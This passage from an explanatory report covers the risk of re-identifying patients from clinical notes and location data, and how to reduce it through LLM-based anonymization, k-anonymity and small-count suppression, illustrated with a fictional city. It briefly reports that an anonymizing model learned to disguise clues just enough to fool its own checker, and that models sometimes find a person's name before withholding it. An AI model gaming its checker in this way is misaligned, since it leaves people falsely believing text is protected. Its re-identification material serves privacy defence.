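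The annotators had missed some of these identifiers too. Across the 100 notes, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not labelled. An expert reviewed 49 of these, covering 22 local terms, and judged all of them to be real identifiers. The researchers then labelled those terms wherever they appeared in ten of the notes, which added 227 labels. On these ten notes, the model's score with standard instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7% once the new labels were counted. With the local instructions, it was 98.0%.

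These figures probably exaggerate how common the problem is. The researchers chose the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most, and the expert reviewed only terms the models had flagged. They also wrote the local instructions after studying the model's mistakes on the same 100 notes. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained few local terms, one of the purpose-built programs removed 97.6% of the identifiers. The errors in the labels still matter to any data holder, because a program's published score is based only on the identifiers that annotators labelled.

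Of the 227 added labels, 209 were geographic, including hospital abbreviations, building and campus names, and codes for particular operating rooms. These labels identify places where patients received care rather than their homes. How much they reveal about where a patient lives depends on how far patients travel for care there. Families travel a long way to a specialist children's hospital, so its name narrows the search very little, but a code for a small clinic by the Port Ellery ferry would narrow it to a few streets.

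The place of care can also help identify someone directly. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital records that included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. The researcher used news reports to uniquely match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

The evidence about identifiers in general is more reassuring. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, reports on a study that combined fifteen detection programs, and concludes that replacing the identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe" when enough programs are used. Jiang and colleagues can also be right, because the programs are designed to detect identifiers, and a diagnosis is not one. Reducing what the remaining text reveals would mean rewriting it, which is a much larger change than replacing identifiers.

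### From six predictions to one patient

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could use the six predictions to find the patient. For each attribute, the intruder keeps the model's most likely answer, or its top few. Searching a patient database for everyone who matches produces a shortlist, and the intruder picks one person from it at random:

P(right patient) = P(patient is on the shortlist) × 1 / (number of people on the shortlist)

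If the shortlist contains the patient 10% of the time and has 30 people on it, the chance of picking the right patient is 10% × 1/30, or about 0.33%. Keeping more answers makes the shortlist more likely to include the patient, but also longer. The researchers tried all 5,760 combinations. The best gave a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, or about one in 300. An intruder who ignored the notes and assumed the most common value for each attribute would have succeeded at best 0.0091% of the time, or about once in 11,000 attempts. Using the notes made the intruder about 37 times as likely to succeed.

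The 0.34% figure is the highest of thousands of results, so it applies to an intruder who has found the best settings. The intruder could find them by testing different settings on notes whose patients are already known. Training the model required such notes anyway, although 1,000 examples were enough for it to do better than guessing on every attribute.

Obtaining the database is a bigger obstacle. Jiang and colleagues point out that voter lists give names, addresses, birth dates and sex. But the experiment did not predict birth dates. It used the year and month of the note instead, along with insurance type, and voter lists don't include note dates or insurance type. The intruder would need something close to the hospital's own register of patients and visits. A hospital employee or someone who had bought stolen records might have that, but a curious neighbour would not.

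Some of the predictions also required little inference. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time, but scrubbing leaves words like "she" and "pregnant" in the text. Safe Harbor also allows the year to stay. The paper does not report how the result changes without the home area, so the 0.34% does not show how much location contributed.

In other respects the test understated the risk. A real intruder would not pick at random from 30 people if the note also mentioned an occupation, a rare condition or a brewery. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound. That is true for an intruder who already has the labelled notes and the database, but for most others the real figure is likely to be much lower.

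### Can the rate apply to 278 million people?

Jiang and colleagues extend their result to MIMIC-IV, a widely used research dataset of about 50,000 patients from a Boston hospital, and estimate that an intruder could identify roughly 170 of them. The estimate is reasonable as an illustration, provided the intruder has a complete list of the hospital's patients and a model that works as well there as on the original data.

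They then apply the rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and estimate that more than 800,000 are exposed, although multiplying the two numbers gives about 945,000. This extrapolation doesn't work for a single nationwide search, because a larger database makes the shortlist longer. If 30 of a hospital's 170,283 patients match a set of predictions, about 49,000 of 278 million people would too, assuming the same mix of people.

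Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, provide a way to calculate the most that such a search could achieve. Suppose an intruder knows certain facts about everyone in a database of n people and picks at random among those who share them. The expected share of correct picks is

κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/|S(x)|

where S(x) is the group of people who share person x's facts, |S(x)| is its size, and the sum runs over everyone in the database. A group of four contributes four quarters and a group of 1,000 contributes 1,000 thousandths, so every group adds exactly 1. The share is therefore the number of groups divided by n.

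The six attributes can divide people into at most 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 groups. Even if a model predicted all six perfectly for 278 million people with one note each, the intruder could expect to pick the right person at most 5,760 times, or for about 0.002% of them, compared with 0.34% in the hospital test. More detailed attributes would raise this limit, and an intruder searching nationwide would want finer areas than New York's boroughs and "others".

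The larger figure could be right if intruders attacked each hospital separately. That would take about 1,600 attacks on systems the size of this one, each with its own labelled notes and patient list.

Some methods weaken more slowly than this as the population grows. Rocher and colleagues estimate that one facial recognition system could identify 62% of people among everyone on Earth, whereas identifying authors by their writing style becomes much less reliable beyond about 100 to 1,000 candidates. The rate depends on how well the information distinguishes one person from another, and six broad attributes do this poorly.

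### Stronger models and unusual patients

A stronger model could do better than BERT, but the same formula limits the improvement if the model predicts only these six attributes. In a database of 170,283 patients, perfect predictions would identify about 3.4% of them, ten times the reported maximum. A current model poses a larger danger because it could use any detail in a note and compare it with other sources, as the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested did with online profiles. It would also need no labelled notes from the hospital.

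It is less clear how well this would work on clinical notes. Palacios and colleagues did not test whether anyone could re-identify patients from the notes their models had de-identified, and they recommend using a language model to test this.

Rocher and colleagues warn that a low average rate is not enough to conclude that the risk is low, because some people may still be easy to identify. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* found that an intruder can sometimes identify a particular person with high confidence even when few people in the population are unique. In the Port Ellery table, the scrubbed note in record 4 could describe thousands of people, but the one in record 3 would probably still mention the steps up from the ferry.

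## Removing location clues from text

The hospital could hide a clue like the ferry steps in record 3 by deleting named places, replacing them with broader ones, substituting invented ones, having a language model rewrite the passage, or withholding the text. The table shows each choice applied to that record's note.

| Choice | Note as published | What a reader learns about his home |
|---|---|---|
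| Delete named places | Breathless on the steps up from the ferry to his door. | As much as before, since the note names no place |
| Use broader terms | Breathless on the climb from public transport to his door. | It is uphill from a stop or landing |
| Substitute an invented place | Breathless on the steps up from the market to his door. | Something false |
| Rewrite | Breathless when climbing steps. | Almost nothing |
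| Withhold | (no note) | Nothing |

The first four versions keep the main clinical fact, that climbing makes him breathless. The rewritten one omits that he has to climb to get home, which would matter to anyone studying how housing affects people with lung disease.

### What software deletes and what it leaves

Staab and colleagues tested the first option on the Reddit comments in their dataset. They used a commercial tool, Microsoft's Azure Language Service, to replace locations, addresses, people, organizations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%.

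They also broke the results down by how hard the researchers had found it to work out each answer. These figures combine location with age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2 | 61.5 |

The software helped most where the writer had stated the fact, with a drop in accuracy of 41.1 points. The large drop at level 4 fits this pattern, because those answers often depended on looking up a name, such as that of a local event, which the software deletes. The drop at level 5 was only 7.7 points, but that level had just 13 labels, and the drop reflects a single label, from nine right answers to eight. The decline from level 1 to level 3 is better evidence, because those levels contain far more labels.

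### Gaps, inventions and broader terms

If the hospital's staff count "ferry" as a place and delete it by hand, the note will mention "the steps up from the [removed]", and in a harbour city many readers could fill the gap. Replacing the word with an invented place leaves no gap to fill. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compares the two methods in a trial of 100 queries. A language model recovered 1.53% of the original details from messages with visible placeholders and none from messages with invented substitutes. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

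Invented details also help hide any real ones the software misses, since a reader can't easily tell a real street name from the fake ones around it. But they make the data false. A researcher who took the market literally would look for steps in the wrong part of town, so the hospital would have to explain which kinds of detail it had changed. The false details might also lead an intruder to identify the wrong man.

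Broader terms fail when the rest of the passage still points to the same place. *Beyond PII* gives the example of a synthetic comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the palace's name to "a famous palace", but a language model could still infer Munich because few famous palaces are said to have that ghost. A human volunteer hid the location better by also changing the monarch to a man, the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the ornate halls to plain ones.

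### How well people edit their own text

That volunteer was one of 240 US adults whom Wang, Feamster and colleagues recruited for *Beyond PII*. Each participant read four short synthetic comments and judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer from them. Every comment revealed one attribute. Participants spotted location more often than any other attribute, 67% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They spotted occupation only 21% of the time.

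The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. They gave ChatGPT the same task and also tried Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from messages to chatbots.

| Who or what rewrote the comment | Inference blocked |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
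| Rescriber, with broader terms | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change, and its developers did not design it to hide indirect clues. All four figures combine the eight attributes, so none shows how often an edit hid a location. Still, the participants failed nearly three quarters of the time, even though they knew what to hide.

Participants' rewrites seem to have failed most often because they changed the wording but left the clue. The researchers examined 124 of the rewrites and found that 60% involved paraphrasing, which worked in 37% of cases. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, using a broader term in 67% and making the statement vaguer in 71%. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are higher than in the full study, and the 71% figure is based on only 14 rewrites. The differences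 among the three better strategies may be due to chance, but paraphrasing probably is less effective than the others.

Hospital staff have an advantage over these volunteers because they know the city. But they may overlook a mention of the ferry steps because the place is too familiar to seem revealing.

### One model guesses and another rewrites

Some clues contain no name for software to find. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of someone who walked over to see "this left shark thing" after their final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there. The researchers' solution, adversarial anonymization, uses one language model to find such clues and another to remove them:

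1. The guessing model reads the text, tries to infer the chosen attributes and explains its reasoning.
2. The rewriting model receives the text and the guesses, and deletes or generalizes the words behind them.
3. The guessing model reads only the new version and tries again.
4. The loop ends when it can no longer infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

For record 1, the guessing model might first pick out the brewery as a clue, and the rewriting model might change it to "a nearby factory". In the next round, the guessing model might infer a home close to industry, and the rewriting model might change the note to "Wheeze worse with some smells at home". Removing the brewery hides the location, but it also removes clinical information, because the brewery could be what is making her wheeze.

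Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit profiles, each with no more than about 700 words. GPT-4 did both the guessing and the rewriting in the loop, and also made the final guesses. Across eight attributes, those final guesses were 86.7% accurate on the original text, 66.3% after Azure, 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. Five rounds of rewriting without feedback from the guesses protected the text less than two rounds of the full loop.

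The results for location depended heavily on the level of precision.

| GPT-4's accuracy on location (%) | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Azure | 59.2 | 14.3 | 24.6 |
| After one round | 61.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| After two rounds | 46.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| After three rounds | 46.1 | 0 | 1.3 |

Cities and states became very hard to guess, while countries remained easy. According to the researchers, this is because references to a city or state are usually more specific and so easier to remove. The first row also helps explain the earlier 55%, since much of what GPT-4 still got right after Azure was probably the country. Port Ellery's hospital needs to hide the neighbourhood and street, which this test did not cover, but the better results for more precise places are encouraging.

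The text lost some of its meaning with each extra round of editing. The researchers asked 50 people to rate how well the edited versions of synthetic comments preserved the originals. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for Azure, whose asterisks also made the text hard to read. But these people were judging comments for an online conversation, where a small change of fact rarely matters. Staab and colleagues suggest that traditional masking may suit patient records better, because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

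### Removing the evidence behind a guess

Several methods from 2026 are designed to identify the evidence for an inference more exactly. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measure which words a model weights most just before it answers, and also have a model set out its reasoning step by step. They give both results to the rewriting model. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) list the clues that together support an inference and separate those the writer needs to make their point from those they don't. Their method weakens mainly the second group. In record 3, that might mean keeping the mention of the steps and dropping the ferry.

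In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to do both the guessing and the rewriting on the user's own computer. They penalized it whenever a guessing model was confident, even if the guess was wrong. When they penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just well enough to mislead that guessing model, and a stronger one recovered them.

The table compares location accuracy after each method with the results for Azure and the original loop, where the researchers reported them.

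| Test | Unaltered (%) | Azure (%) | Original loop (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 73.6 | – | – | 6.9 |
| Shen and colleagues, Reddit-style questions and answers | 59.3 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Shen and colleagues, synthetic comments | 32.8 | 10.3 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, main set | 47.0 | 36.2 | 6.7–9.7 | 5.0 |
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, harder set | 89.1 | 79.6 | 21.7–22.7 | 20.9–21.2 |

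The new methods are not clearly better than the original loop at protecting location, but they have other advantages. On the questions and answers, the method Shen and colleagues propose scored 0.96 out of 1 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.83 for the loop. Azure removed between about a tenth and more than four fifths of the correct guesses, depending on the collection of text, so its result on one collection is a poor guide to its result on another. The harder set probably resembles clinical notes most, because its clues lie in the context rather than in explicit identifiers. The rewriting methods designed for anonymization still left about a fifth of the locations in that set guessable, and a program that only paraphrased the text left about three quarters.

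The 6.9% figure comes from Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023 that guesses poorly. On one set of comments that Yan and colleagues had rewritten, it got 24% of all attributes right, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got 34%.

They also tried adding a string of characters to the text that makes a model refuse to guess, which reduced location accuracy to zero. That wouldn't protect a published note, because an intruder could delete the string, switch to another model or read the note themselves. A model may also refuse after it has identified someone. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of language models with web search, found that in 37% of the responses that withheld a person's name, the model had already found it while searching.

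### A different guesser may still succeed

The loop stops when its own guessing model fails, but a different model might still succeed. Staab and colleagues found that weaker models underestimated how much a text still revealed. GPT-4 also rated its own final round of rewriting about four points more protective than other strong models did.

Anonymized text faces a harder test when the intruder can search the web. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of the interview transcripts that Anthropic had published, all of which an agent had already linked to a particular person or small group. They anonymized the transcripts in several ways and had three agents try to link them again. They also measured how much useful information about the interviewees and their views remained.

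| Method | Transcripts re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that removes names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA begins with a web-search model that lists details that could identify the person. The loop then hides those details and the eight standard attributes, and a last step rewrites only the affected phrases. When the researchers limited AURA to the eight attributes, the agents re-identified between 3 and 14 people. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from identifying which details to hide. If the hospital set a loop to hide only location, the text could still mention an unusual operation or job that leads to the patient's name, and someone might then find the address in a directory.

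These transcripts were already vulnerable, so the counts are not typical rates. They are consistent with *AgentDoxx*, which found that after software had masked the names in a sample of identifiable transcripts, at least one agent could still identify the person in 85.3% of them.

### What happens to the clinical facts

Even a tool meant only to remove identifiers can damage a clinical note. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 204 referral letters and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries. Presidio wrongly removed about 18% of the ordinary words in the letters and 7% in the summaries. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose language model, removed less than 2% in each. The 18% is probably too high, because the researchers did not label details of doctors and clinics in the letters as identifiers, so removing them may have counted as a mistake.

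The usual accuracy scores count losing "the" and losing a diagnosis as equal errors. They also miss a problem specific to language models, which may change a note when asked to write it out in full. One existing check predicts diagnosis codes from the note before and after editing and compares them. Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that it misses most changes to a patient's history, family situation or job, which can affect treatment without affecting the codes. A model would also be likely to alter these details when hiding where someone lives.

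Rewriting can distort more of the text than masking can. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh had another model rate how well each method preserved the meaning of the harder comments. Their small model scored 0.48 out of 1 at its best balance of privacy and usefulness, and 0.36 at its most private. The original loop, using larger models, scored between 0.68 and 0.81. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that such loops are prone to "utility collapse" when they run on small local models.

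A hospital can keep a model from adding invented facts to a note by having it list what to remove instead of writing a new note. The toolkit in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* works this way. It looks up each listed item in the original note and ignores any that aren't there. The model can still remove a fact by mistake.

### Who sees the original note

Using a commercial model to protect a note means sending the unprotected note to the company that runs the model. Hospital policies and data agreements often forbid this. The toolkit avoids this by running on one graphics card inside the hospital. In its most thorough setting, it found all but 10 of the 889 identifiers (98.9%) in a set of nursing notes.

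During development, the language model missed 23 place names, and a second program trained on clinical notes recovered 19 of them. Asking the language model to check its own work made the results worse, because it then rejected about a quarter of the genuine identifiers. But the toolkit looks only for identifiers, not for clues like the ferry steps.

A hospital that wants to hide such clues without sending its notes elsewhere needs a rewriting model that runs locally. The one that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained hid location about as well as the larger models did, but with the loss of meaning described above. Li and colleagues also got good results with openly available models that a hospital could run itself, but their list of risky details came from a separate model with web search. Searching the web for a patient's unusual details reveals them to the search company, so the hospital would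 have to skip that step or use invented cases to learn what to look for.

### Withholding the text

If neither masking nor rewriting is good enough, the hospital can keep the notes private and publish a few coded facts from them. Record 3 would have "yes" in a column for breathlessness on exertion, and no column would mention the ferry. The hospital could use a local model to fill in the column and have a clinician check a sample against the notes. Researchers would lose any detail that nobody had thought to code, such as the steps or the smell in the bedroom. If a researcher needed one of these details, the hospital could look for it in the original notes, check how many patients it would single out, and then add a column for it.

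## Grouping people into areas and setting a minimum group size

Even if the hospital withholds every note, the area, age, sex and diagnosis in the Port Ellery table can still single out a patient. The hospital can make this less likely by using larger areas or by leaving out any group below a minimum size. Both make the data less useful, and no single area size or minimum group size suits every release. Two US rules are common starting points. HIPAA's Safe Harbor sets a minimum number of residents per area, and the agency that runs Medicare sets a minimum count for groups in published tables.

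### The 20,000-person rule

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital may publish the first three digits of a patient's ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area formed by all the ZIP codes that start with those digits. Otherwise it has to publish 000. In its guidance, HHS, the US health department, lists 17 prefixes whose populations were too small in the 2000 census and tells hospitals to use newer figures where they exist.

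Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022), in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, trace the origin of Safe Harbor's 20,000-person minimum. In 1999 HHS proposed allowing no area smaller than a state, but it agreed to smaller areas after public comments. It chose 20,000 partly because census research suggested that larger areas added little protection to a file with about six demographic variables. A file with more variables may need larger areas. In another study that HHS relied on, nine variables made 25% of records unique in a population of 25,000, and leaving out occupation lowered this to 10%.

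Most prefixes cover far more people than the rule requires. In 2020 the average prefix had 397,372 residents, and only 13 prefixes were too small. With 2.5 people per home, Port Ellery would have about 475,000 residents, so three digits might reveal little more than the city. Some researchers get finer maps by merging neighbouring five-digit ZIP codes until they reach 20,000 people. Krzyzanowski and Manson explain that this breaks the rule, though they think it is probably too strict. Safe Harbor would not allow a US hospital to publish Area 12 either, despite its roughly 40,000 residents, because a borough is not a ZIP prefix. The hospital would need HIPAA's other route, in which an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

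Coarse areas make people much harder to single out. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, compared with over 50% for full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. But the threshold is based on the number of residents rather than patients, and a diagnosis may apply to only one resident in 20,000. Safe Harbor covers such cases only by also requiring that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient who was in the news for giving birth to an unusually large number of babies at once.

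### Small counts

ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains a rule for researchers who use data from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes. These researchers may not report any count from 1 to 10, or any figures from which a reader could work one out. Under this rule, Port Ellery's hospital could not publish even the totals for its six-row table, four patients in Area 12 and two in Area 15.

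Hiding the small number is often not enough, as an example from ResDAC shows.

| Age | True count | One count hidden | Two counts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 70–74 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 75–79 | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| 80–84 | 94 | 94 | hidden |
| 85 and over | 6 | hidden | hidden |
| Total | 2,690 | 2,690 | 2,690 |

If the researcher hides only the 6, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other four counts from the total. If the researcher also hides the 94, the reader learns only that the two oldest groups add up to 100. Merging them into one group, "80 and over", gives the same information more plainly.

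Percentages can also disclose a small count. If one table shows 200 white patients with diabetes and another shows that 4% of them have stage III cancer, a reader can work out that eight of them have it.

### Working out k

Six rows are too few to show how a minimum works, so suppose the hospital extends its table to everyone it treated in a year and gives ages in ten-year bands. The table below shows what happens to one group as an intruder adds details. All the numbers are invented.

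| What the intruder knows | Matching patients in the file | Matching residents |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Area 12 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Also female | 1,100 | 20,400 |
| Also aged 30–39 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Also has asthma | 14 | 240 |
| Has tuberculosis instead of asthma | 2 | 6 |

The smallest group determines k for the whole file. If diagnosis counts as a quasi-identifier, the two women with tuberculosis bring k down to 2. If it doesn't, they belong to a group of 120. The hospital therefore has to judge whether an intruder might already know the diagnosis. A relative or colleague often will, though a neighbour may not.

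If all k people in a group are equally likely to be the right one, an intruder has a 1/k chance of picking correctly. The hospital can therefore decide the highest risk it would accept and take the reciprocal to get the minimum group size, as *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children* describes. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* describes a pharmaceutical company that chose a limit of 0.09, which corresponds to a group of about 11. That is also the smallest count, other than zero, that CMS allows. The 14 women with asthma would meet this minimum, but five-year age bands might split them into groups of eight and six, which are too small.

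HHS sets no universal value for k and says it should depend on who receives the data. *Ten quick tips for protecting health data* likewise recommends more de-identification for public files than for those shared under an agreement. A hospital might accept a k of 5 for a research partner under contract and require 11 or 20 for a public download.

A minimum group size limits the risk to the most exposed patient, which an average can hide. In a file of 100 records with one group of 99 and one unique patient, the average risk is only 2%, but the unique patient's risk is 100%. *The Costs of Anonymization* sets limits on both the average and the highest risk, and doesn't recommend using either alone.

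### In the file or in the population

The table's two columns of numbers apply to different intruders. Someone with participation knowledge, who knows that a particular woman with tuberculosis is in the file, has to choose between two records. Someone who finds one of those records and wants to identify the person has to consider all six matching residents. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* gives the usual names for these risks, "prosecutor risk" with participation knowledge and "journalist risk" without it.

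*Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* compares the risk in 70 datasets when an intruder knows that a person took part and when the intruder doesn't. Every record had a risk above 10% in 50 of the datasets if the intruder knew, but in only eight if the intruder didn't.

It is often hard to find out how many people in an area share the traits listed in a record. HHS describes a file with one 25-year-old man from a region where five 25-year-old men live. An expert who has no population figures for the region assumes that the man in the file is the only one and recommends removing his record. This caution removes a record that may have been safe to publish.

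Port Ellery's hospital should probably rely on the smaller count, even where it knows the larger one. It is the only hospital in the city, so anyone who knows that a neighbour became seriously ill last year can guess that she is in the file.

### Eleven vague details

A record with many columns can be unique even if every column is vague. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this can happen when doctors describe a patient to a chatbot a little at a time without giving a name. The counting works the same way for a row in a published table.

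The researchers used records of 133,262 synthetic patients, since publishing such counts for real patients could itself help an intruder. They sampled 5,000 of these patients and revealed up to 11 details about each:

- decade of age, gender, race, ethnicity and marital status
- main diagnosis, second diagnosis and main medication
- whether the record listed any procedures, and whether it listed any allergies
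- year of the first visit

After each detail, they counted how many of the 133,262 patients still matched. The decade of age alone left a median of about 13,700. By the end, 79.9% of the sampled patients were in a group smaller than five, and 64.6% were unique. It took a median of seven details to shrink the group below five, or four if the rarest details came first. The order affected only how quickly the group shrank, because the same set of details always leaves the same group.

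These percentages may not hold for real patients. The program that generated the records made their details less related than those of real patients. Many people with diabetes take metformin, for example, so learning the medication after the diagnosis may rule out few of them. The groups would also be larger in a larger population. An intruder would still need a list of names with the same details, so the 79.9% is the share of patients left in small groups, not the share an intruder could name.

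None of the 11 details was a location. Adding a location could not enlarge a group, and if location were independent of the other details, the group would shrink in proportion to the area's share of the population. Area 12 has about 8% of Port Ellery's homes, so learning the borough would narrow the search roughly as much as learning the decade of age did in the experiment. A citywide group of 50 would fall to about four people. The streets above the ferry have 0.8% of the homes, so learning the neighbourhood would reduce a group of 500 to about four. The group would shrink less if the details included an illness concentrated in the area, because more of the matching people would live there.

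### When the intruder knows several places

Grouping people into larger areas protects them much less if an intruder knows several of the places they go. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015), Yin, Wang and colleagues studied the call records of 4.57 million mobile phone users in Shenzhen, China, over 34 days. Each record gave the time of a call and the phone mast that handled it. They merged nearby masts into squares up to 2,800 m wide and counted how many users remained unique.

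| What the intruder knows | Unique before merging | Unique with 2,800 m squares |
|---|---|---|
| The two places the person visits most | 17% | 1% |
| The three places the person visits most | 49% | 12% |
| Four points in space and time | 75% | 40% |
| Eight points in space and time | 80% | 64% |

The first two rows cover only frequent callers, who averaged at least one call a day and made up 37% of users. The last two cover all users. A person's two most visited places are probably home and work. A point in space and time is a place where the person was at a known moment, such as a café they posted from. The researchers enlarged the squares but left the times unchanged, which probably helps explain why the larger squares gave so little protection against an intruder who knew eight points.

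When the intruder knew only the most visited place, almost nobody was unique even before merging. A file with one home area per patient is therefore much easier to protect than one that lists every clinic visit by date and place, for which the hospital would also have to make the dates coarser. Wang and Kwan (2020), in *Daily activity locations k-anonymity for the evaluation of disclosure risk*, similarly argue that a count based only on homes cannot measure the risk in GPS data, which also reveal where people work and shop.

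The Shenzhen data came from one phone company and covered nearly 30% of the city's population, so some of the users who were unique in the file would have had a match elsewhere in the city. Researchers disagree about how much this lowers the risk. One method for extending such results to a whole population assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one match. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* proves that this method always gives the lowest possible estimate, and it reports much higher uniqueness in real data.

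### What k does not cover

A minimum group size (k) does not hide a diagnosis that everyone in the group shares, as with the two women with HIV in Area 15. In an example from *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, all the 20-year-old women from one county have the same diagnosis, so a larger k would not help.

Weatherhead and colleagues mention two stricter requirements that address this. One, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different diagnoses. In the six-row table, the hospital could remove the area and use a single age band of 30–59. The four women would then form one group with asthma, tuberculosis and two cases of HIV, and the neighbour of the 52-year-old would put her chance of having HIV at one in two, instead of being certain she has it. A group of 20 with 19 cases of HIV and one of asthma would meet a requirement of two diagnoses but reveal almost as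 much as if all 20 had HIV.

The other requirement, t-closeness, is that the mix of diagnoses in each group must resemble the mix in the whole file. This limits what the neighbour can learn, but it can also hide differences between areas that a researcher is looking for. If asthma is twice as common in Area 12 as elsewhere, a researcher could not see this from a file in which every area has a similar share of asthma.

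Two tables that each meet the minimum can still reveal a small group when compared. Suppose the hospital publishes a count of 31 patients with HIV in Area 12. Later, for a different study, it publishes a count of 29 for Area 12 excluding the streets above the ferry. Both counts are well above ten, but subtracting one from the other shows that two patients live above the ferry. Monthly running totals can have the same problem, because the difference between two months may be a single new patient. The hospital needs to keep a list of everything it has published and check each new table against it.

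Outside knowledge can also make some members of a group more likely matches than others, which raises the chance of a correct guess above 1/k. If five women match a record and a neighbour knows that three of them were abroad all year, only two remain. A clue in a note can have the same effect.

### What the analysis loses

In *The utility of Zip4 codes in spatial epidemiological analysis* (2023), Ajayakumar, Curtis and Curtis measured how much grouping cases into larger areas interferes with the search for disease clusters. They simulated an outbreak of 1,000 COVID-19 cases at real addresses in the county around Cleveland, Ohio. SaTScan, a standard program, found five clusters using the exact addresses. The researchers then moved each case to the centre of its area and ran the program again. The smallest area they used was the ZIP+4 code, which usually covers part of a street or one large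 building.

| Area | Match with the original clusters (0 to 1) | Original clusters missed | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP+4 code | 0.89 | 0 of 5 | 6.3 |
| Street segment | 0.29 | 2 of 5 | 10.5 |
| Census block group | 0.01 | 4 of 5 | 383 |
| Five-digit ZIP code | 0 | 4 of 5 | not given |

Here k counts nearby homes, as in studies of displaced points, rather than matching records. The areas that best preserved the clusters gave people the least protection. With ZIP+4 codes, 73% of addresses had a k below five. Ajayakumar and colleagues consider these codes acceptable for partners who work together in a secure setting, but advise against sharing maps of the results.

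The loss also depends on the method of analysis. With block groups, a second program matched the original clusters with a score of 0.45, compared with 0.01 for SaTScan. With five-digit ZIP codes, it reported 32 clusters that did not overlap any of the originals, because moving everyone in an area to the same point makes them look clustered. A method designed for area counts should avoid that mistake, so the test may overstate the harm, but no method can find a cluster on one street from a single count for the whole ZIP code.

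Area totals can also mislead people about individuals. Area 12 might contain both the brewery and an unusually high number of people with asthma, all of whom live at the other end of the borough. Someone who saw only the totals could wrongly conclude that the brewery makes people ill. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, and Ajayakumar and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of aggregation in their 2019 paper. Large areas can also lead to poor decisions. Krzyzanowski and Manson describe a study of how to distribute protective masks to health workers in a pandemic, in which planning by three-digit ZIP code would have left some communities with too many masks and others with too few.

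### Choosing the area and the threshold together

The hospital can usually enlarge a small group in more than one way, and the best choice depends on how the recipient will use the data. For example, if the hospital removed age and sex, the two women in their thirties with tuberculosis in Area 12 might join a group of 12 tuberculosis patients in the borough, which would suit someone deciding where to open a clinic. If it kept age and sex but removed the borough, they might join a group of 11 women across the city, which would suit someone studying tuberculosis in younger women.

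Removing the two records would leave the rest of the file more detailed, and may be the best choice if only a few groups are too small. It is a poor choice for a study of rare diseases, because the study is about the patients in those small groups. If the hospital removes records, it should tell researchers roughly how many and of what kind, without giving a count small enough to expose someone.

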